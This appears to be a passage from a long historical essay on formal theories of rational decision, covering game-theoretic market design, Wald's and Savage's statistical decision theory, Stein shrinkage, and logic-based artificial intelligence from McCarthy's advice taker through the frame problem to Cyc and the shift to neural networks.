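Anatol Rapoport, a mathematical psychologist who used game theory in his research, became one of the nuclear strategists' leading opponents. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964) he objected that they reasoned from guessed utilities and probabilities, and so treated moral questions as technical ones. Philip Green's *Deadly Logic* (1966) argued that the scientific appearance of deterrence theory concealed political assumptions, including some about how Soviet leaders would behave.

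The game of chicken shows that Rapoport was right about the numbers. But if Wohlstetter and Leonard are also right, analysts seldom used game theory to reach decisions, so it deserves less of the blame for American nuclear policy than its critics supposed, and also less of the credit for keeping the peace.

In *The Irrational Decision*, Recht (2026) extends the complaint well beyond nuclear weapons. He traces how mathematicians from the 1940s onwards came to define rationality in a way that made every decision a statistical question of risk, and argues that human problems also call for intuition, morality and judgement.

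### Auctions and matching

Game theory had much more influence on practice from the 1990s, when economists began to use it to write the rules of markets. William Vickrey had already analysed one such set of rules in 1961, for a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a licence is worth 100 to a bidder. Bidding 90 would not lower the price, but could lose the licence to someone who bid 95. Bidding 110 would make a difference only if the highest rival bid were between 100 and 110, and the bidder would then pay more than the licence is worth. So the best bid is exactly 100, whatever the others do. The seller doesn't have to know anyone's payoffs, because the rules give each bidder a reason to reveal them.

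In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission began auctioning radio spectrum under rules based largely on proposals by the economists Paul Milgrom, Robert Wilson and Preston McAfee. Winners paid what they had bid, unlike in Vickrey's auction, but the designers used game theory to work out how bidders would exploit each rule. The commission sold many licences at once, over repeated rounds, so that a company could switch to another licence if one became too expensive. To keep bidders from holding back to watch their rivals, the rules required them to stay active or lose the right to bid later. Other governments soon adopted similar auctions.

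The theory of matching began with Lloyd Shapley, who had worked on RAND's games of attack and defence, and David Gale. In 1962 they described a procedure that could, for example, assign new doctors to hospitals:

1. Each doctor applies to the hospital they like best.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it prefers, up to the number of its places, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected doctor applies to the next hospital on their list, and hospitals may drop earlier applicants for better ones.
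4. When no rejected doctor has anywhere left to apply, the provisional places become final.

No doctor and hospital will then both want to drop an assigned match to pair with each other. If a doctor prefers another hospital to the one they got, that hospital has already rejected them and has since filled its places with people it likes at least as much.

American hospitals had been using an equivalent procedure since the early 1950s. They had arrived at it by trial and error, after years of competing for students by making offers earlier and earlier. Alvin Roth recognised the equivalence in 1984 and argued that the procedure had lasted because its results were stable. In the late 1990s he and Elliott Peranson redesigned it, partly to accommodate couples who wanted jobs in the same place. Roth and his colleagues later designed a system for assigning pupils to New York's high schools, as well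 as exchanges that find compatible kidneys for patients whose own donors do not match.

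## Statistics: axioms with a weak hold on practice

Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, was applying game theory to statistics while RAND's mathematicians were applying it to war. He treated every statistical problem as a decision. Leonard Savage, who had worked in the same wartime research group as Wald, then tried to base statistics on axioms about rational preference. Economists adopted Savage's axioms as their standard account of rational choice, but most researchers who analyse data still work without them.

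### Wald's decision rules

Wald introduced his approach in 1939 and gave it a general form in a 1950 book. As Giocoli explains in *From Wald to Savage* (2011), a decision problem consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, a loss for each action in each state, and an experiment whose results depend on the state. A decision rule assigns an action to every possible result. The rule's risk in a state is its expected loss if that state is true.

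Suppose a navy must accept or reject a batch of shells. In a good batch 10% of the shells are duds, and in a bad batch 50% are. The loss is 10 for accepting a bad batch, 4 for rejecting a good one, and 0 for a correct decision. If the navy can test one shell first, it has four possible decision rules.

| Rule | Risk if the batch is good | Risk if the batch is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 0 | 10 |
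| Accept if the shell works | 0.4 | 5 |
| Accept if the shell is a dud | 3.6 | 5 |
| Always reject | 4 | 0 |

A rule is inadmissible if another rule has risk at least as low in every state and lower in at least one. Accepting only after a dud is inadmissible, because accepting only after a working shell is better for good batches and no worse for bad ones. The other three rules are admissible, so the table alone gives no reason to prefer one of them over the others.

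A Bayesian gives each state a prior probability, its probability before the test, and chooses the rule with the lowest average risk. If the prior probability of a bad batch is below about 7 per cent, that rule is to always accept. Between 7 and 42 per cent it is to follow the test, and above 42 per cent it is to always reject. No prior makes it best to accept only after a dud.

In 1947 Wald proved a general version of this, the complete class theorem. Under certain conditions, for every decision rule there is a Bayesian rule whose risk is no higher in any state. Statisticians who refuse to use priors therefore lose nothing by choosing a rule that is Bayesian for some prior, but the theorem doesn't determine which prior.

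Wald rejected Bayesian philosophy and used priors only as a mathematical tool. When no prior was available, he tentatively recommended minimising the maximum risk, as if nature were the opponent in a zero-sum game. The navy should then randomise, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. If it follows the test with probability 0.47 and otherwise rejects the batch, its risk is about 2.3 in either state.

Wald's most practical result came before the general theory was complete. In 1943 a navy captain, Garret Schuyler, complained that statisticians wanted thousands of test rounds when an experienced officer could see the answer much sooner. Wald responded with the sequential probability ratio test, which tracks how many times more probable the results are if a batch of shells is bad than if it is good. Suppose half the shells in a bad batch are duds, compared with a tenth in a good one. Each dud then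 multiplies the ratio by 5, and each working shell multiplies it by 5/9. To keep both kinds of error to about 5 per cent, the navy rejects the batch when the ratio reaches 19 and accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19. It would therefore reject a batch if the first two shells were duds and accept it if the first six worked.

The method saved so many observations that the US authorities kept it secret until 1945. The general theory was much harder to apply. In 1950, months before he died, Wald told the International Congress of Mathematicians that he had explicit solutions for only a few special cases.

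### Savage's seven postulates

Savage thought Wald's theory needed a better account of what makes a decision rational, and he gave one in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, second edition 1972). His example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The consequence of each act depends on whether the egg is good. Using the saucer leads to a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash either way.

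Savage's postulates concern a person's preferences among acts. In simplified form they are:

1. The person can rank all acts, with ties allowed and no circles.
2. If two acts have the same consequences outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what those shared consequences are.
3. Learning that an event has happened does not change which consequences the person prefers.
4. If the person would rather bet on one event than on another, changing the prize does not reverse the choice.
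5. The person is not indifferent between all consequences.
6. The person can divide the world into events so improbable that changing an act's consequence in any one of them would not reverse a given preference.
7. An act that is better than every possible consequence of another act is at least as good as that act.

The second postulate comes from what Savage called the sure-thing principle. A businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would win. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

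Savage proved that anyone who satisfies all seven of his postulates acts as if maximising expected utility. In his theorem, unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's, a person's choices determine the probabilities as well as the utilities. For example, if someone offered a dollar for picking a good egg chooses the brown one over the white one, they consider the brown one more likely to be good.

People often violate the postulates. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The two choices differ only in that a yellow ball loses either bet in the first and wins either bet in the second. By the second postulate, that difference should not reverse the preference.

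Savage could answer that he was describing how people should choose, not how they do. He wrote that noticing circular preferences of his own felt much like finding a contradiction in his beliefs. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) argues that this answer is not enough, because the case for the postulates as norms also depends on assumptions about people that experiments have refuted.

Taken literally, the theory also requires a person to choose a single plan for the rest of their life. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and said people should apply the theory to small, artificially limited problems, though he admitted that he could not say how to select them.

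### The justification Savage did not find

In a 1959 London lecture, published in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962), Savage recalled that he had meant his book to give existing statistical methods a better justification, not to replace them. Most of those methods were frequentist, meaning they interpret probability as how often something happens in the long run. Savage hoped to derive them from his axioms, partly by treating Wald's minimax rule as a compromise within a group whose members hold different opinions.

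The derivation failed, as Savage acknowledged in the preface to the second edition. He wrote that in the later chapters he had taken up one frequentist method after another and admitted each time that he had found no justification for it. "Freud alone could explain", he added, how his promise to justify them had survived so many revisions. By then he thought minimax rules and almost all of the usual significance tests were ill-founded.

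An example from the London lecture shows why the two approaches conflict. A researcher finds 6 red-eyed flies among 100. The researcher may have planned to examine 100 flies, or to continue until finding the sixth red-eyed one. If λ is the proportion of red-eyed flies in the population, the probability of the data under either plan is a constant multiple of λ⁶(1 − λ)⁹⁴. The constant cancels out in Bayes's theorem, so a Bayesian with a given prior draws the same conclusion under either plan.

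A frequentist who wants an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions, has to know when the researcher planned to stop. When 6 of 100 flies have red eyes, the usual unbiased estimate of the red-eyed proportion is 6/100 if the researcher planned to examine 100 flies, and 5/99 if the researcher planned to stop at the sixth red-eyed one. Under the likelihood principle, only the probability of the actual data should matter. The principle makes the disagreement exact and therefore clearer, but George Barnard and Ronald Fisher had already recommended it to statisticians on other grounds.

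Savage then campaigned for Bayesian methods outright. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, the statisticians he addressed in the 1960s were sceptical and sometimes fiercely hostile. He had far more success with economists, who hadn't been his intended readers. Giocoli finds it puzzling that a project that failed in statistics triumphed in economics, and suggests that postwar changes in American business schools may have helped.

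### Stein's paradox

Wald's concept of admissibility led to a surprising result. Suppose each of k quantities is measured once, with independent, normally distributed errors that have the same known variance, σ². The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. In the mid-1950s Charles Stein proved that these estimates are inadmissible when k is at least three and the loss is the total squared error.

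In 1961 Willard James and Stein gave a formula that does better. If the measurements are x₁ to xₖ, and S is the sum of their squares, the estimate of the i-th quantity is

(1 − (k − 2)σ²/S) × xᵢ.

This usually moves every measurement towards zero. It helps because random errors spread the measurements out, so S exceeds the sum of the squares of the true values by kσ² on average. The expected total error is lower whatever the true values are, even if the quantities are unrelated. But the guarantee applies only to the total, so the estimate of any particular quantity may get worse.

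Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations*, used the method to predict 18 baseball players' batting averages for the rest of the 1970 season from their averages over their first 45 times at bat. Their version moves the estimates towards the players' overall average instead of towards zero, so it replaces k − 2 with k − 3, which is 15.

The overall average was 0.265, so the variance due to chance was about 0.265 × 0.735/45, or 0.0043. The squared distances of the 18 averages from 0.265 add up to about 0.0825. Since 1 − 15 × 0.0043/0.0825 is roughly 0.21, each estimate keeps about a fifth of the player's distance from the overall average. Roberto Clemente started with 0.400, which the formula reduces to 0.294, and he hit 0.346 for the rest of the season. The total squared error for all 18 players was about 0.077 for the plain averages and 0.022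 for the shrunken estimates.

Efron and Morris also used the method to estimate rates of disease, and in 1979 Robert Fay and Roger Herriot described how the US Census Bureau used a version of it to estimate incomes in small places. Shrinkage is now common. Gelman and Vehtari (2020) list eight ideas in *What are the most important statistical ideas of the past 50 years*, and at least two of them, regularisation and Bayesian multilevel models, pull noisy estimates towards simpler values. Stein's theorem is only partly responsible for this. Charles Henderson had developed a similar method for ranking breeding cattle by 1950, and later researchers introduced ridge regression, another form of shrinkage, to deal with unstable coefficients.

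### What researchers report

In 1975 the statistician Dennis Lindley, Savage's collaborator, published a paper called *The Future of Statistics: A Bayesian 21st Century*. But most published research still relies on the p-value, the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. Savage came to reject this kind of test.

Chavalarias, Wallach and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of Reporting P Values in the Biomedical Literature, 1990-2015*, searched 12.8 million abstracts by computer. The share that gave a p-value rose from 7.3 per cent in 1990 to 15.6 per cent in 2014, according to RheumNow's *The Increasing and Disappointing P Value*. For randomised trials in 2014, the share was 54.8 per cent.

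The team also read a random sample of full papers. Of the 99 with data, 55 reported p-values, and none used Bayesian methods. Only four gave confidence intervals for every reported effect. A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95 per cent of repetitions. The Hospitalist reports that, in the abstracts of 796 papers with data, 111 gave an effect size, 18 a confidence interval and none a Bayes factor. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

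Finding no Bayesian papers among 99 is compatible with a true share of up to about 3 per cent, and the study covers only biomedicine up to 2015. Still, the gap between 55 papers with p-values and none with Bayesian methods is large, and p-values became more common during the period when Bayesian methods were supposed to take over.

Researchers who use p-values have a less unified theory, which combines Fisher's ideas with those of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who disagreed with him. Efron's *R. A. Fisher in the 21st Century* (1998) describes Fisher's philosophy as a series of shrewd compromises between Bayesian and frequentist views, with some features of its own that were particularly useful in applied work.

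Savage might not have been very surprised that the axioms had little influence on practice. In *Recent Tendencies in the Foundations of Statistics* (1958), he agreed that explicit study of a subject's foundations is "usually of relatively little practical importance", because common sense and experience develop a science more securely. But he thought statistics was becoming an exception, and he expected the likelihood principle to simplify it soon.

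### Cheap simulation

Bayesian methods spread after 1990 mainly because the arithmetic became manageable, not because statisticians found the axioms more convincing. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate death rates at 50 hospitals together. Finding the probability of any one combination of rates with Bayes's theorem requires dividing by a total over all possible combinations. With just ten possible values for each hospital, there are 10⁵⁰ combinations to add up.

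Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids computing the total. In its simplest form, the computer starts from any combination and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the new combination is more probable, given the data. If the new combination is only a third as probable, the computer accepts it one time in three. In the long run it visits each combination in proportion to its probability, so the analyst can get the answer from a record of the visits. Each step uses only the ratio of two probabilities, in which the unknown total cancels.

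Physicists published this method in 1953, a year before Savage's book. In 1990 Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith showed statisticians how widely they could use a related version, and free software followed. The axioms had not changed since 1954, so they cannot explain why Bayesian methods spread when they did. Gelman and Vehtari's list includes general-purpose computational algorithms and also adaptive decision analysis, which continues Wald's line of work.

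Savage's axioms may still have mattered indirectly, by persuading a small group of statisticians to keep developing Bayesian methods until computers were powerful enough to make them practical. But the axioms were not the only source of support for these methods. Savage credited a 1959 book by Robert Schlaifer with great influence on practical statistics and management, and said that Schlaifer had developed the book's ideas independently.

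Drug regulation is a recent example of Bayesian practice without Bayesian foundations. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis in trials of drugs and biological products. Hogan Lovells' *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials* (2026) notes that these methods had previously played a limited role in pivotal drug trials. The FDA's announcement gives practical reasons for using them, such as their ability to incorporate results from earlier studies, which is especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases with few patients to recruit.

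The guidance also covers operating characteristics, a term used in the FDA's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026). These include how often a trial of a given design would declare a useless drug effective, which is a frequentist measure. That frequency depends on when the researchers plan to stop, but under the likelihood principle the plan is irrelevant once the data are in. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reads the guidance mainly as requiring companies to justify their priors and success criteria and evaluate the operating characteristics in advance, not merely as allowing Bayesian designs.

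### Three explanations for the weak hold

One explanation is that the axioms cover little of a statistician's work. They require a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong. A navy that is certain every batch is good satisfies the axioms, and it will accept every batch whatever the tests show. Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi argued in *Philosophy and the Practice of Bayesian Statistics* (2013) that good Bayesian analysts, besides updating probabilities within a model, simulate data from the fitted model, compare the results with the real data, and change the model if the two look different. Savage's theory doesn't allow for this checking and revision, because someone who follows it strictly must assign a probability to every possibility at the start.

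Barnard had made much the same objection to Savage in 1959, saying in the discussion printed in *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* that nobody can ever list all the hypotheses that might explain some data. Lindley later conceded part of the point. In *The Philosophy of Statistics* (2000), he put more emphasis on constructing models than on formal inference, and accepted that constructing them cannot be as systematic. John Nelder, in comments reprinted in *Philosophy of Statistics* (2012), agreed with most of Lindley's paper but thought it was about statistical mathematics, whereas he was interested in statistical science. The dispute is about how much of the work is modelling, and Lindley and his critics held similar views on that.

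John Tukey offered a different explanation in *Conclusions vs Decisions* (1960). He distinguished deciding to act for now as if something were true, given the consequences and the alternatives, from concluding that it is true, which means accepting it until unusually strong evidence turns up against it. Scientists mostly want conclusions, which other people will use for purposes the researcher can't foresee, so no single loss function covers them all. Fisher had similarly refused to assign a loss to mistaken scientific judgements.

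Savage had an answer to Fisher that also applies to Tukey. He said in 1958 that science has goals, so mistakes cause losses, however subtle, and that nobody had stated a non-economic problem of inference precisely enough to solve it. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks errors in science cause no loss. But it doesn't help a researcher write down the loss function, and without one the researcher can't use Wald's theory to decide what to do.

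Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) suggests a third reason. The purpose of an analysis is often to predict, and analysts can measure how well a method predicts by testing it on data they have held back, without a theory of rational belief. Breiman's argument is strong where test data are plentiful, but weaker for a question like whether a new drug causes a rare side effect. People who build predictive systems still usually train them to minimise an average loss, so they use Wald's vocabulary without relying on his theorems.

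### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians can accept that practitioners ignore the axioms and argue that ignoring them makes practice worse. Lindley (1990) says in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures* that Wald left out coherence, the requirement that a person's judgements fit together, and that adding it leads to the Bayesian view. Someone whose betting odds are incoherent will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money.

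The misuse of p-values partly supports this reply. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work. Their tests detect 80 per cent of the treatments that work and wrongly pass 5 per cent of the rest. The researchers will announce 80 real successes and 45 false ones, so 36 per cent of the announced successes are false, although every one has a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who considers the prior probability of success will not mistakenly put this figure at 5 per cent.

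But this calculation needs only Bayes's theorem and a count of past successes, which frequentists accept too. Savage's axioms would not prevent selective reporting either. Ioannidis (2019) notes that 96 per cent of biomedical abstracts with p-values include one of 0.05 or less, and that researchers tend to highlight their most favourable results. Researchers who use Bayes factors can also run twenty analyses and publish only the best. Lindley also granted the main objection to Bayesian methods, that probabilities are hard to assess. A coherent analyst with a poor prior may do worse than an incoherent one with a good test, and no one can tell from the axioms which of the two a given researcher will be.

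## Logic-based artificial intelligence: knowledge written as axioms

Savage's axioms require a person's beliefs to fit together, but they don't supply any beliefs. The founders of logic-based artificial intelligence planned to supply them by writing what an agent knows about the world as sentences of logic, from which a computer would deduce what to do.

### Acting on what a program can prove

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, presented the plan at a conference in England in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy 1960) proposed a program called the advice taker. In its main example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program is given the facts that the car is at home, that home and the airport are in the same county, and that one can walk anywhere at home and drive anywhere in the county. It deduces the instructions to walk to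 the car and then drive to the airport, and it carries out each instruction it deduces. To change its behaviour, a user would only have to tell it something new.

In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), McCarthy and Patrick Hayes developed this into a "reasoning program" that looks for a strategy it can prove will work and then executes it. Agents of this kind later ran into the Löbian obstacle. McCarthy and Hayes divided intelligence into an epistemological part, which represents the world so that solutions follow from the facts, and a heuristic part, which finds those solutions. They thought most researchers were working on the heuristic part, and devoted their paper to the epistemological part.

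They also considered evolving intelligent programs by simulated natural selection. They wrote that this might succeed but seemed dangerous, because a program whose designer did not understand its intelligence "might get out of control". They expected that trying to understand intelligence would work sooner. Soares and Fallenstein made a similar case for theory 45 years later.

### The frame problem

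To prove that a plan will work, a program needs a description of what each action changes and what it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One axiom states that painting an object gives it the new colour, and another that moving an object puts it in the new place. Someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms imply that it is in the garden, but not that it is blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changed its colour.

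The designer can add two frame axioms, stating that moving an object doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its position. Half of the four axioms then describe what stays the same, and that proportion grows as the world gets bigger. With 20 actions and 50 properties, if each action changes one property, the designer needs 20 axioms for what changes and 980 for what doesn't. The frame problem is how to represent what stays the same without writing all 980 of those axioms.

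An obvious remedy is a single rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence of a change. Classical logic can't express this rule because it is monotonic, so adding a premise never removes a conclusion. A program that has concluded that the object is still blue must be able to withdraw that conclusion when it is told that someone dropped the object into white paint. Around 1980 several researchers invented non-monotonic logics, which allow this. In McCarthy's version, called circumscription, the axioms state that properties persist except in abnormal cases, and the program considers only the interpretations with as few abnormal cases as possible. Raymond Reiter's version lets a program conclude that a property persists whenever this is consistent with everything else it has concluded.

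### The Yale shooting problem

Logicians studied these systems in detail but seldom tried them on practical problems. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried them on a very simple one. Fred is alive and a gun is unloaded. Someone loads the gun, waits a moment and shoots Fred. Under the axioms, loading the gun makes it loaded, and shooting Fred kills him if the gun is loaded. People expect Fred to die, but two sequences of events fit the axioms equally well.

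| Action | Expected sequence | Unexpected sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Load | The gun becomes loaded | The gun becomes loaded |
| Wait | Nothing changes | The gun becomes unloaded |
| Shoot | Fred dies | Nothing changes |

Each sequence contains two changes, so minimising change does not favour the expected one. Circumscription proves only that either Fred died or the gun somehow became unloaded. In Reiter's logic, a program may select the unexpected sequence and conclude that Fred survived.

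The unexpected sequence arises because the program can reason backwards from the rule about shooting. It assumes that Fred, like everything else, stays unchanged. If he is alive after the shot, the gun cannot have been loaded, so it must have become unloaded during the wait. Hanks and McDermott found the same problem in every non-monotonic logic they examined.

Commenting on a draft in January 1986, McCarthy suggested in *Notes on "Temporal Reasoning and Default Logics"* (1986) putting any definite knowledge into the default itself. For example, the rule for night should state that it lasts until dawn, so that dawn is not an exception to a general rule that things persist. For the gun, this would mean writing that it stays loaded until somebody fires or unloads it.

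Other researchers proposed assuming that changes happen as late as possible. This gives the right answer for Fred, since the gun stays loaded through the wait. But if someone parks a car, comes back two days later and finds it gone, the proposal implies that the thief took it at the last possible moment.

### A solution with little effect

In 1991 Reiter published a solution that works in ordinary logic. It drew on earlier work, including Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990), which treats worlds where the effects of every action are fully specified. Reiter's method uses one axiom for each property, listing every action that can change it. The gun is loaded after an action if the action was loading it, or if it was loaded before and the action was not shooting. Fred is alive after an action if he was alive before and the action was not shooting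 with a loaded gun. The gun is therefore loaded after the first step and stays loaded through the second, because waiting is not listed as an action that unloads it, and the shot kills Fred. The 50 properties in the larger example need 50 axioms instead of 1,000.

Reiter's older default rule also turned out to work if the designer writes effects as one-way rules. A program can then infer from a loaded gun that Fred will die, but not from Fred's survival that the gun was unloaded.

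The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as more or less solved, but the solution did not revive the research program. One reason is that a designer can list everything that affects a gun in a puzzle, but not everything that might affect a real one. Another is that the software still has to work out which facts matter. When a robot takes a cup from a cupboard, a spoon in the cup moves too. The robot can now fill the cup, which matters if it is making tea, and the shelf is bare, which matters if it is cleaning. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules for recognising the relevant context would need a wider context of their own, and so on without end.

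Even after Reiter's solution appeared, one speaker in the *NRAC Panel Discussion on Theory Evaluation* referred to the "miserable state" of research on non-monotonic reasoning and action. Researchers who built robots without logical representations did not encounter the logical frame problem in their daily work.

The frame problem revealed how much people take for granted when they reason about change. Nobody had noticed this until McCarthy and Hayes tried to write that reasoning down. The philosopher Daniel Dennett credited AI with discovering a deep problem about knowledge "unnoticed by generations of philosophers".

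### McDermott's recantation

In the late 1970s Hayes proposed writing down a large part of everyday physical knowledge, which he called naive physics, before anyone built programs to use it. He began with liquids, which are hard to describe because they split and merge. A lake remains the same lake while its water flows away, so Hayes had to distinguish the liquid in a place from the particular water there. A small group of researchers took up the project, but nobody came close to covering everyday physics.

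Drew McDermott had supported this work and helped invent non-monotonic logic. In *A Critique of Pure Reason* (1987), he explained why he had changed his mind. He reconstructed the case for the program roughly as follows.

1. An intelligent program needs a great deal of knowledge, and researchers should write this knowledge down before deciding how the program will use it.
2. They need a notation with an exact meaning, and logic has one, because its semantics defines which states of the world make a sentence true.
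3. Without a program to run, they can test their axioms only by checking what follows from them by deduction.
4. The plan can therefore succeed only if a large part of ordinary reasoning is deduction, or close to it.

McDermott thought the fourth statement was the program's unspoken assumption and was false. A doctor who infers influenza from a fever is looking for the best explanation, and the evidence does not prove it. Someone planning a journey picks a reasonable route without proving that it will work. Non-monotonic logic was supposed to cover such cases. But in the Yale shooting problem, researchers knew the right answer in advance and adjusted the logic until it gave that answer. A simple program could get the same answer by working forward through the events. McDermott concluded that researchers could not develop a theory of what people know separately from a theory of how they use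 that knowledge.

Hayes's reply, which he had been making since 1977, was that logic is a theory of what representations mean and leaves open how a program should reason with them. Robert Moore had added that people often have incomplete knowledge, such as knowing that the keys are in the car or the kitchen but not which. Any notation that can express "or", "not" and "some" will need much of logic's apparatus, even if the notation is not called a logic.

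These are good defences of logic as a notation, but they give less support to the plan to write the knowledge first. If programs reason in other ways, checking what the axioms imply is a poor test of whether they are useful.

### The Fifth Generation project and Cyc

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry had meanwhile invested in deduction as a way of computing. Its Fifth Generation project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about $400 million. The project aimed to build parallel computers for logic programming, in which a program is a set of logical sentences and running it means searching for a proof. The ministry hoped these machines would converse and translate. The engineers built working machines with hundreds of processors, but ordinary processors were improving faster and cost less, and almost no one bought the machines.

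Douglas Lenat started Cyc in Texas in 1984 because AI programs kept making mistakes that anyone with common sense would avoid. The project tested the idea that they made these mistakes because they lacked knowledge. According to Afflictor's *It Was Just Barely Doable*, Lenat estimated at the outset that it would take twenty years and tens of millions of dollars, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success. He expected that once his staff had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would learn the rest by reading, and for a time he forecast that this would begin around 1995. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) reported about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-written axioms, after 100 person-years of work. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) put the totals at tens of millions of assertions and 2,000 person-years.

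The staff looked for knowledge that writers leave out. To understand "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader has to know that horses have heads and barns don't. The staff wrote such facts in logic, as generally as they could. They replaced about a hundred million statements such as "no moose is a mouse" with a single rule that animal groups do not overlap unless one contains the other.

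Lenat and Marcus show how Cyc would infer whether a person watching their daughter's first step is smiling. The rules it uses are that daughters are children, people love their children, a first step is an achievement, the achievements of people we love make us happy, and happy people smile. Cyc assumes the person is not smiling and derives a contradiction. Each rule is only usually true, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. This makes long chains of rules risky. If ten independent rules each hold 95 per cent of the time, all ten hold only about 60 per cent of the time.

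Cyc also had a general theorem prover for use as a last resort. Lenat noticed that more than a million calls to it in a row had timed out, and in about 2013 his team switched it off. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. More than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one for balancing chemical equations, were already doing the work. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the team asked human experts how they avoided such long reasoning and often wrote another reasoner. This supports both sides of the 1987 debate, because Cyc kept logic as a language for stating knowledge, as Hayes recommended, but general deduction was useless in practice.

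Cyc did have paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic that let doctors ask in English for patients suitable for a study and see the reasoning behind each choice. In another project with the clinic, Cyc looked for causal chains that could explain statistical links between mutations and diseases. One chain linked a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps and predicted a raised vitamin D level, which researchers could look for in the patients' records.

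These are useful applications, but Lenat's goal was general intelligence. In *Cyc* (April 2025), Liu put the cost at $200 million and found no evidence that Cyc had achieved this goal, though the company's secrecy makes the system hard to assess. Wolfram is kinder in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). He agrees with Lenat that AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge, and considers Cyc a magnificent experiment that showed the need for more than logic.

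### Three diagnoses

Lenat thought earlier programs failed because they had too little knowledge. Cyc is strong evidence that hand-written knowledge is not enough, although a defender can always argue that Cyc needed more. A lack of computing power does not explain the failure of general deduction well either, because if ten rules apply at every step, a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further.

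Another diagnosis is that logic was the wrong formalism, because most everyday knowledge is uncertain. In the 1980s Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks, the best-known type of probabilistic graphical model. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each uncertain quantity has arrows pointing to it from the quantities that directly influence it. The designer specifies the probability of each quantity for every combination of its direct influences. A complete table of probabilities for 30 yes-or-no quantities would need about a billion numbers, but a network needs at most 240 if no quantity has more than three arrows pointing to it.

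Such a network handles a kind of reasoning that separate rules get wrong. Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a 1 per cent chance of happening tonight, independently, and the alarm rings if and only if at least one occurs. When the alarm rings, the probability of a burglary rises to about 50 per cent. If the radio then reports an earthquake, the probability of a burglary falls back to 1 per cent, because the earthquake accounts for the alarm. A rule for inferring burglary from the alarm cannot make this correction unless its author anticipated the earthquake.

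Soares used Pearl's work as a precedent in the comments on his 2015 essay for MIRI. The programmer Jacob Cannell had argued that AI, like computer graphics, is a field of approximations too complex for formal analysis. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists, could have said the same in the 1970s. They would have been wrong, because Pearl and others supplied the missing concepts and made a class of improvised methods obsolete. Soares thought AI still lacked other such tools.

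Cannell answered that graphical models had quickly replaced expert systems in only a few areas, such as medical diagnosis. In robotics, vision, speech recognition and games, he said, hand-built systems had lasted for decades and neural networks were finally replacing them. He was wrong about speech. Engineers there already used hidden Markov models, which are simple graphical models, though they had adopted them in the 1970s, before Pearl's theory. Cannell was right on the main point, and the evidence has grown since. He listed most Go programs as still hand-built, and the following year a neural network beat one of the world's best players.

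Soares had also imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI builds its model of the world. He expected a clear explanation of the algorithm, and wondered whether Cannell expected the programmer to answer that it was "a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Cannell instead predicted that designers would know in some detail what the circuits were doing. The neural net answer, which Soares found implausible, is the closest to what happened.

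This favours the diagnosis that learning was a better route than writing knowledge down. Language models learned from text much of the common sense that Lenat's staff had entered by hand. Lenat was right that a general AI needs an enormous amount of knowledge, but wrong that it had to start with a large store of explicit axioms. The other diagnoses are still partly right, because learning on this scale needed computing power that nobody had in 1987 and uses statistical methods. But designers now do not understand how their programs' intelligence works, as McCarthy and Hayes warned could happen. This lack of understanding makes a theory desirable, though the history of McCarthy and Hayes's own research program gives little reason to expect one in time.

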